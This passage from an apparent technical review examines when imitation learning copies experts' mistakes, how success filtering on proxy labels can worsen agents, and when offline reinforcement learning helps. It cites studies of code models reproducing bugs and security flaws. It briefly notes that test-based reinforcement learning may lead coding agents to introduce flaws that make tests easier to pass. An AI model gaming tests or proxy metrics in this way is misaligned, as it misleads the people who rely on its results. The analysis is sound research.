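In any one situation, a model that chooses each action as often as the experts do has an expected reward equal to the average of theirs, so it never outperforms the best expert. A model that always takes the most likely action in effect follows a vote among the experts, which can produce better choices than any single expert makes. Zhang and colleagues prove that this happens if an expert usually makes the best choice and otherwise acts at random. It also happens if each expert is reliable in one area and guesses in the others.

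### Individual mistakes and shared mistakes

Whether the vote helps depends on how the experts go wrong. Suppose a type of fault has one right repair, and the engineers choose it 40% of the time. The rest of their choices might be spread over six wrong repairs, or might all be the same wrong repair.

| | Engineers choose the right repair | Engineers choose a wrong repair | Clone is right if it follows the probabilities | Clone is right if it takes the most likely action |
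|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes differ | 40% | 10% for each of six | 40% | 100% |
| Mistake is shared | 40% | 60% for the same one | 40% | 0% |

The engineers are equally good in both rows. A model that always takes the most likely action makes no mistakes in the first row, but makes the shared mistake every time in the second.

This is how both chess results can be true. Maia's prediction is its single most likely move, so the blunders it predicts correctly are usually ones that many players of that level would make. The blunders it misses include those peculiar to one player, which a vote removes. The restarts in World A are like the second row because 80% of the engineers' choices are the same mistake, so averaging them won't help.

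Further measurements support this explanation but don't prove it. Lowering the temperature of the model trained on the weakest players from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of its moves that were Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by only 2.15 percentage points on average, with much larger gains in a few positions, as one would expect if the vote mainly prevents occasional blunders. Players' moves also varied least in the data for the third model, which would have left fewer individual mistakes to remove.

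However, the third model may have failed for a simpler reason. All three models ended up near 1500, which may be about as well as a model of that size can play without seeing the board.

The experiment wasn't strictly outcome-blind, either, because each training record included the result of the game. The result came after the moves, so the model couldn't use it to imitate only the winners. But learning to predict who won may have helped it tell good positions from bad ones.

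Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three ways a model might surpass its sources. One is voting, which they call skill denoising, and the others are skill selection and skill generalization. They study all three with simulated experts who know different things.

### Bugs that programmers later fixed

Code allows a test that chess doesn't, because researchers can sometimes search the text a model learned from, though the early studies couldn't. In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) gave several models the code leading up to each of 16,899 bugs from Java projects and checked what the models wrote next. Each bug was confined to a single statement that a programmer had later corrected. Codex, the OpenAI model behind GitHub's Copilot coding assistant at the time, reproduced the bug 4,452 times and the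 correction 2,267 times. In the other 10,180 cases it wrote something else.

The two-to-one ratio seems to come from copying, but the dates make that less certain. Programmers had fixed every one of these bugs by February 2019, and OpenAI collected the training data in 2020 or later, so an up-to-date copy of each project would have contained the correction.

The ratio is also weak evidence of whether Codex makes more mistakes than people. The researchers chose places where a programmer had already made a mistake, so the human error rate in their sample is 100%. Codex repeated the mistake in 26% of those places.

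The bugs that Codex reproduced had also taken programmers longer to fix, a median of 265 commits (saved sets of changes) compared with 106 for the bugs where Codex wrote the correction. Long-lived bugs have more time to spread into other people's copies of the code, which would make Codex more likely to copy them. But a bug may also survive because it looks right, and a model could then make the same mistake without copying it.

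Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, ran a similar test with seven models on 546 bugs. The average model produced 151 lines that matched or resembled the correction and 149 that matched or resembled the bug. GPT-4o reproduced the exact bug in 27.8% of cases and the exact correction in 27.7%. On a collection of bugs from 2021 to 2023, these figures fell to 6.2% and 11.2%. The drop in both suggests that GPT-4o had memorized some correct and buggy lines from the older projects, although the two collections also differ in ways other than age.

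Guo and colleagues also tried to remove the bugs by voting, picking the answer most similar to the other models' answers. Among the picked answers that resembled either the buggy or the corrected code, only about 51% were closer to the correction. Models trained on much the same public code probably share mistakes, so voting among them should help little.

### Checking what was in the training data

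The closest thing to the full test comes from Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*. They used the same 16,899 bugs but chose models whose training code is largely public, in a collection called the Stack v2. For each bug, they searched the collection for both the faulty version and the corrected one. They then measured which version each model found more predictable, using perplexity, a score that is low when the model gives high probabilities to the pieces of text in a line. The results for one model, StarCoder2-7B, follow the order that copying would produce:

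| Found in the training data | Share of bugs | Model favors the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correction | 14% | 62% |
| Neither version | 67% | 57% |
| Both versions | 13% | 51% |
| Only the bug | 7% | 44% |

The result depends on the choice of score, though. If each line is scored by its least likely piece of text, the correction usually scores higher than the bug in all four groups. It even does so more often when the data contained only the bug (78%) than when it contained only the correction (68%).

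The researchers also had the models write the code themselves, five times for each bug. The models produced the bug more often than the correction in all four groups. This tendency was strongest when only the bug was in the training data and weakest when neither version was. Having only the correction in the data helped little.

So the models seem to copy bugs they have seen, but copying particular lines can't be the whole explanation, because the models also produced the bug more often than the fix when the training data contained neither version. The models may have learned the mistake from similar lines elsewhere, or the lines may be easy to get wrong. The groups also differ in other ways. Bugs for which the data contained only the faulty version had lasted 14,152 commits on average, three times as long as bugs for which it contained neither version, so the first group may be harder to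 spot.

A training set can contain a bug but not its correction, partly because programmers copy files between projects and don't always update the copies. *Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) reports that about 17% of the files in the Stack v2 have a newer version, and that about 17% of those newer versions fix a bug, so roughly 3% of all the files contain a bug that someone has already corrected elsewhere. Even a smaller, more carefully selected part of the collection has 19,944 files that lack the fix for a publicly listed security flaw.

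### Security flaws in code written by agents

A security flaw is an example of a mistake that doesn't show up right away, because the program works, the tests pass, and the harm comes only if an attacker finds the weakness. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) examined code that Copilot wrote in situations where security mattered. They advised developers to stay vigilant and to use security tools both when training such models and when generating code. Some researchers blamed the flaws on training that favors likely code over safe code, but they couldn't check this because OpenAI hadn't published the training data.

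Current agents are far more capable but still write insecure code. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) describes 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities, with instructions that never mention security. Six leading agents produced working code in 74% to 91% of tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure in only 25%. *SecureForge* (2026) reports that leading models write insecure code even when specifically asked for secure code, so leaving security out of the instructions isn't the only cause.

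These results show that the flaws exist, but neither compares them with the training data to find where they came from. Developers now also train their agents with reinforcement learning, often by rewarding code that passes tests. If the tests don't check security, this training may leave a copied flaw in place or introduce a new one because it makes the tests easier to pass. A flaw in a finished product is therefore weak evidence of copying. The base models that Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested are more informative because they learned by predicting text.

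Researchers can't easily change a commercial model's training data, but they can change the code it sees while it works. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) did this in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, using 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects. In each task, they removed code where a memory flaw had once occurred and asked an agent to write it again. They varied only whether similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check. They then tested the agent's code with an input known to trigger the flaw.

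All five agents wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure. The share of secure results fell by 35 percentage points on average, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it fell from 91% to 42%. In a second set of tasks, three agents wrote new web applications next to existing ones they didn't need to consult, and the drop was about 8 points.

This is the clearest demonstration of copying among the code studies because the researchers controlled which version the agents saw. However, the agents were copying code they read during the task, not what they had learned in training.

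The agents often copied flaws that they could recognize. When asked to review their own insecure code, they identified the problem in 70% of cases. When asked to explain how they had written it, they pointed to similar code elsewhere in the project in 77% of cases.

Instructions changed how much the agents copied. In the web tasks, telling one agent, GLM 5.3, to follow the existing style doubled the harm from insecure neighbors from 4.5 to 9 points. A warning not to copy bugs from existing code did less harm than the style instruction, but it also reduced the benefit of secure neighbors. The warning seems to have made the agents copy less overall without making them much better at choosing what to copy.

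### False beliefs in text

A model trained to predict what people write should learn to repeat their false beliefs. Lin, Hilton and Evans called these repeated errors imitative falsehoods in *TruthfulQA* (2021). *TruthfulQA* tests models on 817 questions that people often answer with a misconception. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones, although they did better on ordinary trivia questions of a similar form.

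Copying would produce that pattern, since a model that predicts text better should also predict popular misconceptions better. But the researchers didn't count how often each falsehood occurred in the training text. They also discarded some questions that GPT-3, one of the tested models, had answered correctly, so its score is worse than it would be on a fresh set.

The 58% figure describes models that had learned only to predict text, so it isn't a guide to current assistants. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) shows that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on these questions before training on human feedback, and much better afterward. This suggests that learning to predict text had left many of the falsehoods in place and that learning which answers people preferred helped to remove them. High scores today are harder to interpret, because the questions and answers have been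 public since 2021 and may be in the training data.

### Learning who gets diagnosed

Mullainathan and Obermeyer argued in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017) that a model can copy doctors' decisions even when its developers believe they have trained it on outcomes. They trained a model on hospital records to predict which emergency patients would soon have a stroke. Its strongest predictors included an earlier stroke, but also accidental injuries and screening for colon cancer, which don't plausibly cause strokes.

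Their explanation was that the records show who came to the hospital, got tested and received a diagnosis, rather than who had a stroke. People who see a doctor about an injury or go for cancer screening are more likely to seek help for other problems, so their strokes are more likely to be recorded. *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* also points out that a doctor's perception of the patient shapes some medical data before anyone records it.

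Suppose 100 people have strokes in each of two groups of 1,000 patients, but doctors diagnose 80 of the strokes in the first group and only 40 in the second. The recorded stroke rates would be 8% and 4%, so a model trained on those records would predict twice the risk for the first group. It would look accurate on held-out records because they contain the same gap. If the hospital then used the model to decide whom to test, doctors would test fewer people in the second group and miss even more of their strokes.

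The 2017 study's evidence for this argument is its odd list of predictors. The study doesn't measure how many strokes the doctors missed, so it can't show how closely the model's errors match theirs. That would require evidence about patients whom doctors didn't test, which Mullainathan and Obermeyer later looked for in a study of heart attacks.

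## What happens when only successful demonstrations are kept?

A developer who suspects that a log contains mistakes can try to remove them by applying ordinary behavioral cloning to only the episodes that ended well. Researchers call this method success filtering, rejection sampling, or success conditioning. It needs a test of success, such as whether a program gives the right answer or whether an engineer closed a ticket the same day. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, notes that developers use the method to train language models on the models' own correct answers, and robots on attempts that a success detector has classified as successful.

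Keeping only successful demonstrations uses some information about outcomes. Whether this helps depends on how well the test for success matches the outcome that matters, and on what the developer discards along with the failures.

### Aircraft that never came back

In 1943 Abraham Wald, a statistician advising the US military, studied how to estimate which parts of an aircraft were most vulnerable to enemy fire. The military could examine only the aircraft that returned. Suppose 100 aircraft are hit in the engine and another 100 in the fuselage, and an engine hit brings the aircraft down 60% of the time and a fuselage hit 10% of the time. Inspectors would count 40 damaged engines and 90 damaged fuselages. If they put armor where they saw the most holes, they would protect the wrong part. Wald took the missing aircraft into account. If enemy fire lands evenly, finding less engine damage among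 the survivors means that aircraft hit in the engine return less often.

The inspectors' error is survivorship bias, drawing conclusions only from cases that passed a selection. Jerker Denrell described how it distorts business advice in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). Managers learn mostly from companies that still exist, because failed companies drop out of view. Suppose 100 companies follow a cautious strategy and each earns 5%. Another 100 follow a risky strategy. Half of these earn 30%, and the other half lose 40% and go out of business. The risky strategy loses 5% on average, but a survey of surviving companies would show it earning 30%. Denrell argued that risky practices can look good for this reason even if they don't improve average performance.

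A filtered log is also a survey of survivors, and the agent that learns from it never sees the other cases.

### What filtering does to a single decision

Let $\pi(a)$ be the probability that the expert takes action $a$, and let $q(a)$ be the share of cases in which that action passes the test. The average success rate is $\bar q = \sum_a \pi(a)\, q(a)$. By Bayes' rule, the action's probability among the episodes that passed is

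$$\pi_{+}(a) = \frac{\pi(a)\, q(a)}{\bar q}.$$

After filtering, the probability of an action is its old probability times its success rate $q$, divided by the average success rate. Cloning the filtered log reproduces these new probabilities. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) derives the same rule for tasks with many steps, where $q$ also depends on what happens after the action.

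In the ticket log, 760 of the 880 tickets that engineers closed the same day were restarts. A clone of those 880 tickets therefore restarts 86.4% of the time, up from 80%.

The developer may care about a different outcome from the one the test measures. Let $g(a)$ be the rate at which action $a$ leads to that outcome, and $\bar g$ its average under the expert's policy. Filtering changes the average by

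$$\sum_a \pi_{+}(a)\, g(a) - \bar g = \frac{\sum_a \pi(a)\, q(a)\, g(a) - \bar q\, \bar g}{\bar q} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(q, g)}{\bar q}.$$

The covariance is positive if the actions that do well on the test also tend to do well on the outcome that matters, and negative if they tend to do badly. For the tickets in World A, where restarts often fail within a month, it is

$$0.8 \times 0.2 \times (0.95 - 0.60) \times (0.50 - 0.90) = -0.0224.$$

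Dividing by 0.88 gives a loss of about 2.5 percentage points. If the company could filter on the 30-day result instead, the covariance would become the variance of the 30-day success rates, which is 0.0256. Dividing that by 0.58 would give a gain of about 4.4 points.

| Training data | Restarts | Closed the same day | Fault stays away for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 tickets | 80.0% | 88.0% | 58.0% |
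| The 880 closed the same day | 86.4% | 90.2% | 55.5% |
| The 580 whose fault stayed away | 69.0% | 84.1% | 62.4% |

Keeping only demonstrations that ended in same-day closure makes the agent worse than one that copies all the engineers' demonstrations, even though the company's measure improves. In World B, where faults stay fixed after a restart but often return after a repair, the same filter produces the same agent, but the share of faults that don't return rises from 82% to 84.5%.

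The covariance in the formula compares actions, not individual tickets. The tickets that engineers close quickly may involve milder faults, which return less often whatever the engineer does. The 880 filtered tickets would then have a better 30-day record than the full 1,000, and a developer might mistake this for proof that the filter works. The agent learns only how often to restart, and it will get the usual mix of faults, so the better record doesn't carry over.

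Repeating the process makes both effects larger. Suppose the company lets each new agent handle fresh tickets, filters the results and trains the next agent on those that pass. Each round of filtering on same-day closure multiplies the odds of a restart by 0.95/0.60. After five rounds, the agent restarts 97.5% of the time and keeps 51% of faults from returning. Five rounds of filtering on the 30-day result would bring restarts down to 17% and keep 83% of faults from returning.

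### A guarantee for the right label

Russo proves that filtering can't make a policy worse when the label measures the true objective. For a single decision, this follows from the covariance formula, since the covariance of a quantity with itself is a variance and can't be negative. Russo extends the result to tasks with many steps. From any state $s$, the success rate rises, relative to its old value, by at least

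$$\mathcal{I}(s) = \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of } Q(s,a)}{\text{average of } Q(s,a)}\right)^2,$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the probability of eventual success after action $a$, and both statistics are taken over the expert's choice of action. Russo's name for this quantity is action-influence, because it measures how much the choice of action affects success. For a single decision, the relative improvement equals it exactly. On the 30-day label, the standard deviation is 0.16 and the average 0.58, so the action-influence is 0.076, and 58% rises by 7.6% of itself to 62.4%.

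The theorem assumes an ideal case in which the expert's choice depended only on the recorded state and the new policy matches the filtered data exactly. The first condition doesn't hold when engineers knew from a phone call that a disk was failing, and no filter gives the agent that information.

The guaranteed improvement can also be tiny. In Russo's example, the expert chooses equally often between two options, one of which succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%. The filtered policy chooses them 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, which raises the overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%. With enough data, a learner could easily learn to always choose the better option and reach 50.5%, so filtering closes only 1% of the gap between 50% and 50.5%. Filtering the tickets on the 30-day result does better, but an agent that always fixed the cause would keep 90% of faults away, and filtering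 closes only 4.4 points of that 32-point gap.

Filtering keeps the agent close to the expert because it only changes how often the agent takes actions the expert already took. An action the expert never took stays at probability zero. For the others, the success rate can't exceed 1, so an action's probability can grow by a factor of at most $1/\bar q$. If 88% of episodes pass the test, no action can become more than 1.14 times as common.

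Russo proposes a practical way to check how much filtering has helped. At any state, the action-influence equals the chi-squared divergence between the new policy and the old one, a measure of how far apart their probabilities are. A developer can compute this divergence from the two policies without running any new trials, and a small value means that filtering has barely helped.

However, the check measures improvement only on the label the developer used. Filtering the tickets on same-day closure moves the policy by a divergence of 0.025, which correctly predicts that same-day closures will rise by 2.5% of their old value, from 88% to 90.2%. The check does not detect that more faults will return.

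### When the label is a stand-in

A label that stands in for the true objective is a proxy outcome. Russo works out how much a policy gains at a given state from filtering on a proxy, compared with filtering on the objective itself:

$$\frac{\text{gain from the proxy}}{\text{gain from the objective}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tilde{\mathcal{I}}(s)}{\mathcal{I}(s)}} \times \operatorname{Corr}(\tilde Q, Q).$$

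The tildes mark quantities that use the proxy. The square root compares how sharply the two labels distinguish between actions, and the correlation measures whether the same actions score well on both. Multiplying out the terms gives the covariance formula again. For the tickets, closure and durability rank the two actions in opposite order, so the correlation is −1. With a square root of 0.58, the gain of 4.4 points becomes a loss of 2.5.

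A proxy can also beat the true objective if it separates good actions from bad ones more sharply. Russo's example has 100 options with rewards between 0 and 1. One option averages 0.9, and its rewards are usually close to that. The other 99 average 0.5, but most of their rewards are close to either 0 or 1. The expert chooses at random, which gives an average reward of 0.504. A faithful filter would keep each episode with probability equal to its reward, and would raise the average only to about 0.507.

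If the developer keeps only episodes with a reward above 0.8, the good option passes about 92% of the time and a typical volatile one about 30%. The good option becomes three times as common, and the filtered policy's average reward rises to about 0.512. With a threshold of 0.99, the good option passes less than 2% of the time, while a typical volatile one passes about 6% of the time. The filtered policy then averages about 0.501, less than choosing at random.

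This is Denrell's result in another form. A very strict test of success favors actions whose results vary widely, because those actions produce most of the extreme successes. Training an agent only on the top 1% of salespeople's deals, for instance, may select for risky promises as much as for skill.

### Mistaking luck for skill

Luck affects filtered data even when the label is the true objective. All 580 tickets whose fault stayed away are successes, but an agent that copies them succeeds only 62.4% of the time, because 400 of them are restarts that happened to last and the agent can't reproduce the circumstances that made them last.

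Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, studied this problem in return-conditioned policies, a close relative of filtering. The return is the total reward of an episode. A return-conditioned policy learns to predict the expert's action from the current state and the episode's eventual return. The developer then sets the return to a high value, and the policy takes the actions that usually came before a return that high. Decision Transformer, a well-known example, uses the same type of network as a language model. Setting a particular return amounts to copying the episodes that had that return.

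The simplest example has three actions that appear equally often in the data. One is safe and always pays 1. The other two are gambles that lose money on average. One gamble pays 1 half the time, but its losses are so large that it averages −2.5.

Suppose the developer asks for a return of 1. All the safe episodes qualify, and so do half of the episodes with that gamble. Two-thirds of the qualifying episodes are therefore safe and one-third are gambles, and a policy that copies them earns

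$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) \approx -0.17.$$

The safe action alone would have earned 1. Collecting more episodes doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same. The gamble always wins in the qualifying episodes, so nothing in them distinguishes it from the safe action.

The original data averages less than −0.5, so filtering hasn't made things worse here. It removed every episode with the other gamble and half the episodes with this one. But a developer who looked only at the selected episodes would expect a return of 1 and get −0.17.

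Paster and colleagues prove that a return-conditioned policy can reliably deliver what the developer asks for only if selecting episodes by their result doesn't change how the environment appears to respond to actions. This condition holds in deterministic environments, where the same actions always have the same effects, so a sequence that worked once will work again. Many standard tests for offline reinforcement learning are deterministic or nearly so, which Paster and colleagues say has hidden the problem. Writing text is also deterministic, because each new word is added to the words before it. An agent that sends emails or restarts servers gets less predictable responses.

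The effect also appears in 2048, a puzzle game that places new tiles at random. The researchers set the goal of building a tile worth 128. Their return-conditioned agent reached it about 60% of the time at best. Increasing the data twentyfold, to 5 million moves, made no difference.

One proposed method, ESPER, groups episodes by how the agent behaved and labels each episode with its group's average return. A network learns the groups and is penalized for using information about chance events. In the gambling example, every episode with the same gamble could go into one group, so a winning gamble would be labeled −2.5 and no longer look like a way to earn 1. In the game 2048, ESPER succeeded about 81% of the time.

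ESPER also did well at Connect Four against an opponent with a specific weakness. Half of the training games came from a player who dropped every piece in the rightmost column, which the opponent had a 20% chance of failing to block. When that happened, the player won quickly, and the win counted as much as a skilled player's. ESPER averaged 0.99 on a scale where winning every game scores 1. It could tell the two styles apart by their average results because it also had the games in which the risky style lost. A developer who has already deleted the failures can't compute those averages.

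### Easier tasks in the training data

Filtering changes how often each situation appears in the data, as well as each action. The same formula applies, with situations in place of actions. Suppose one fault in five is hard, and engineers close half of the hard faults and 97.5% of the others on the same day. Keeping only the faults closed that day reduces the share of hard faults in the log from 20% to 11%.

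In principle, keeping only successful demonstrations needn't change what the agent learns to do about a hard fault, because the agent learns action probabilities separately for each situation. In practice, it leaves the agent with fewer examples of hard faults to learn from. It also removes many of the episodes in which an expert got into trouble, which are the most likely to show how to recover during a long task.

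Song, Xiong and colleagues (2024) call this difficulty bias in *AgentBank*. They note that developers often build training sets by having a strong model attempt many tasks and keeping only its successes. AgentInstruct, an earlier dataset built this way, discarded more than 90% of GPT-4's attempts because they failed.

One test of the bias used WebShop, a simulated online store where an agent has to find products that match a description. An untrained language model scored 17.8 on 300 of AgentInstruct's tasks and 15.8 on WebShop's own test set, which suggests that the filtered tasks were easier. On 300 tasks from AgentBank, a dataset designed to avoid this bias, the scores were 16.2 and 16.0.

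The difference is small and seems to have had little effect on training. Agents trained on the two sets scored almost the same on the WebShop test, 62.4 for AgentInstruct and 62.8 for AgentBank. The bias may matter more for evaluation. Both the untrained model and the agent trained on AgentInstruct did worse on the real test set than on tasks held back from AgentInstruct, so a developer who tested only on held-back tasks would have overestimated the agent.

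Song and colleagues recovered some of the harder tasks by giving GPT-4 its failed attempt and the correct answer, then asking it to try again. They kept the new attempt if it worked when they ran it. Human judges who compared 100 of these with ordinary successes rated 73 pairs equal, preferred the new attempt in 11 and preferred the ordinary one in 16. The technique needs a known correct answer, which the ticket log doesn't contain for the 30-day result.

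### Hiding which attempts succeeded

If failures contain useful information, a developer might keep all the demonstrations and let a capable model infer what to learn from them. An experiment with written instructions tests how much such a model depends on information about which attempts succeeded.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, gave a language model five records of past attempts at a task and asked it to write a "skill", a short document describing how to do that kind of task. An agent then attempted the task with the skill available. The researchers varied how many of the five attempts had succeeded, and whether the model writing the skill could see which ones. They used two agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The success rates on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents perform by typing commands,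 were as follows:

| Past attempts | Codex, labels shown | Codex, labels hidden | Gemini, labels shown | Gemini, labels hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 successes | 75% | 77% | 79% | 42% |
| 4 successes, 1 failure | 73% | 74% | 76% | 49% |
| 3 successes, 2 failures | 78% | 59% | 75% | 40% |
| 2 successes, 3 failures | 68% | 50% | 70% | 37% |
| 1 success, 4 failures | 71% | 55% | 69% | 52% |
| 5 failures | 52% | 39% | 48% | 43% |

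Without any skill, Codex succeeded 59% of the time and Gemini 50%.

Labels made no real difference to Codex's results when at least four of the five attempts had succeeded, probably because almost everything in the records was worth copying. With two failures, hiding the labels lowered the success rate by 19 points. With three failures and no labels, Codex did worse than with no skill at all. On all three of the study's benchmarks, Codex did better with labels whenever at least two of the five attempts had failed.

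Gemini's results are harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues write that hiding labels matters little when every attempt succeeded, but on Terminal-Bench 2, hiding them cut Gemini's success rate from 79% to 42% in that case. The missing labels alone probably don't explain the drop, since there were no failures to confuse with successes. When labels were hidden, the instructions for writing the skill also included a warning not to assume that an attempt had succeeded or failed without evidence, which may have produced more hesitant skills. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench-Pro, Gemini did better without labels in three of the six mixtures.

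The experiment gives only mixed support for keeping failures once they have labels. On two of the three benchmarks, Codex's best result with labels came from a mixture that included some failures, but Gemini's came from five successes on all three. The number of attempts was fixed at five, so each failure replaced a success, whereas a developer with a real log can keep the failures without giving up any successes.

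The model writing the skill could also look for evidence of success or failure in the records, such as error messages, so hiding the labels didn't completely hide the outcomes. The agents' weights didn't change either, so the experiment shows how well a model extracts lessons from mixed records, not what the model would learn from training on them.

### Giving failed attempts a new goal

An attempt that fails at one task may be a good demonstration of another. Suppose a user asks for a supplier below a certain price, and the agent compares seven suppliers and picks one just above the limit. It has failed, but the same steps would correctly answer a request with a higher limit.

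*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) uses this idea to recover training data from failed attempts. One language model identifies what the attempt achieved and writes a request that the attempt would have satisfied. A different model checks whether the attempt satisfies the new request. The method discards attempts with serious errors in reasoning and keeps the steps of the others unchanged.

Ding tested it on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic copies of websites, with 500 successful and 3,000 failed attempts. The second model's check and the other filters left 2,144 of the failures with new requests. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on 200 tasks that weren't in the training data were:

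| Training data | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| Failed attempts with their original requests | 13.9% |
| Successful attempts only | 17.8% |
| Successful attempts and relabeled failures | 26.5% |

Even training on the failures with their original requests raised the score, probably because it taught the model how to operate websites. Relabeling used several times as many examples as the successes alone, so some of its advantage could come from the extra data, but Ding's tests of individual components suggest that most of the advantage has other causes. When the failures were paired with random requests instead of suitable ones, the model completed 20.4% of tasks. The full method also trained the model to prefer the new request over the original one for each attempt. Without that step, the model completed 24.0%.

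Relabeling has a risk of its own, which Eysenbach and colleagues had identified in earlier methods. If a developer pools attempts at different goals and relabels them all by what they achieved, each goal's training data includes actions that people took while pursuing another goal. This causes problems when the goals call for different actions in similar situations. Suppose half the engineers are told to restore service today and always restart, while the other half are told to prevent a repeat and always fix the cause. The second group prevents 90% of faults from recurring. If the company pools both groups' tickets and relabels each by its results, 36% of the tickets labeled as preventing a repeat are restarts that happened to last. An agent that copies those tickets prevents only 76% of faults from recurring. In Eysenbach and colleagues' example with two goals, performance fell by about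 13%.

AgentHER's models also judge each attempt from its own record. They could accurately relabel a restart as a response to "get the service running again today", which might stop an agent from treating it as a complete solution. But they couldn't identify which restarts prevented the fault from recurring for 30 days.

### Learning from the contrast

Failures can also show which step in a task decided the outcome. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RMSWeb*, paired successful and unsuccessful attempts at the same web task and looked for the last point where the situations were similar but the actions differed. This reduced more than 150,000 recorded steps to about 4,500 decisive ones. They then trained the agent on the successful attempt's action at each of those points, using the failures only to find the points. The full method raised scores on three benchmarks by 2.4 to 7.0 points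 for the smaller of two models, but it included several other changes to training, so those figures don't show how much the failures contributed.

A more direct approach is to train the policy to make successful actions more likely than failed ones. In the ticket log, fixes make up 31% of the 580 tickets whose fault did not return, but only 5% of the 420 whose fault returned. Filtering uses only the first figure. Training on both groups also uses the difference between the figures, which is much stronger evidence that fixes work.

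Sarangi and Sinha (2026), in *Learning from Failures*, worked out when the contrast helps. The method they studied minimizes the sum of two penalties. The first is the ordinary cloning loss on successful episodes, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. The second compares a successful action with a failed one in the same situation, and is positive unless the policy favors the successful action by at least a margin $\delta$. The margin applies to the policy's log-probabilities in one version of the method, and to their change from the original policy's in the other.

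For single decisions, both versions provably do at least as well as filtering if $\lambda$ and $\delta$ are large enough, and strictly better if the actions that sometimes succeed also have different success rates. The margin matters because a comparison stops changing the policy once the policy favors the successful action by enough.

For the tickets, the minimum has a simple form when the margin is large. The new probability of a fix is its share among the successes, plus $1/\lambda$ times the difference between its shares among the successes and the failures. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\delta = 2$, this gives

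$$0.310 + (0.310 - 0.048) \approx 0.57.$$

An agent that fixes the cause 57% of the time keeps 73% of faults away, compared with 62.4% for filtering. As $\lambda$ grows, the cloning loss dominates and the advantage over filtering shrinks toward zero. With a margin of 0, the version that measures movement from the original policy would choose a fix 28% of the time and keep 61% of faults away, slightly less than filtering.

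The guarantee doesn't extend to tasks with several steps. Sarangi and Sinha construct such a task where filtering beats both versions for every finite weight and every margin. The version that measures movement from the original policy is never worse than that policy, even on long tasks. The other version can be worse than the original policy if its weight and margin are too small.

These comparisons assume that the labels record the outcome the developer cares about. If the company instead counts a ticket as a success when it closes the same day, fixes make up 14% of the successes and 67% of the failures, so contrasting the two strongly discourages fixes. With the same weight and margin as before, the agent chooses a fix only 3% of the time, and 51% of faults don't return, compared with 55.5% for filtering on closure and 58% for copying every ticket.

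## When does offline reinforcement learning beat copying?

An agent trained on the contrast between successes and failures keeps 73% of faults from returning for 30 days, but one that always fixed the cause would reach 90%. Offline reinforcement learning tries to reach that 90% by estimating how much reward each action brings and choosing the action with the highest estimate.

If the log had a column for the 30-day result, the learner could average the results of each action and always choose a fix. The engineers' preference for restarts would affect only how precise the two averages are. Learning gets harder when tasks take several steps or when the log rarely contains some of the actions.

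### Learning a Q function step by step

Suppose an engineer with a new ticket can either restart the service or run a diagnostic that identifies the cause. In this log, the engineers who ran the diagnostic were in a hurry and restarted the service anyway. On other tickets, an alarm had already identified the cause, and the engineers fixed it. So no engineer ever ran the diagnostic and then fixed the cause.

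Q-learning starts by setting every estimate to zero. It then goes through the recorded steps again and again, and replaces each estimate with the average of

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

the immediate reward plus the value of the best action in the next situation. With a reward of 1 if the fault stays away for 30 days, and no discounting, the estimates are:

| Situation and action | After round 1 | After round 2 |
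|---|---|---|
| Cause known, fix it | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cause known, restart | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| New ticket, restart | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| New ticket, run the diagnostic | 0 | 0.90 |

The reward moves back one step per round. After two rounds, the best policy is to run the diagnostic and then fix the cause, a combination that appears nowhere in the log. Researchers call this stitching. Success filtering would miss it, because new tickets with a diagnostic turned out no better than new tickets without one. (The result does depend on the two groups of tickets having similar faults.)

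Most tasks have too many situations for a table, so a neural network estimates $Q$ instead. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual procedure as repeated regression. In each round, the network learns to predict the quantity above, computed with the previous round's estimates.

### Why rare actions look too good

Suppose the engineers also tried ten unusual remedies, twice each, and each remedy really works half the time. Each has a 25% chance of succeeding both times, so the chance that at least one of the ten does is $1 - 0.75^{10}$, or about 94%. A learner that picks the highest average would then choose that remedy over a fix with a less than perfect record, and would estimate its success rate at 100% when the true rate is 50%.

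Some averages for rare actions are too high and others are too low, but choosing the maximum selects the ones that are too high. The problem is worse for actions that aren't in the log, because the network's estimates for them are guesses. The overestimate also spreads to the values of earlier steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent would try the overrated action, get a poor result and correct the estimate, but a learner with a fixed log can't try the action.

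The effect can be severe even when the log records an expert. Kumar and colleagues compare several methods on D4RL, a public collection of logs from simulated robots, using a scale where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm with no protection against this error, scored 0.7 when trained on an expert's log of a one-legged hopping robot, while cloning the same log scored 109.

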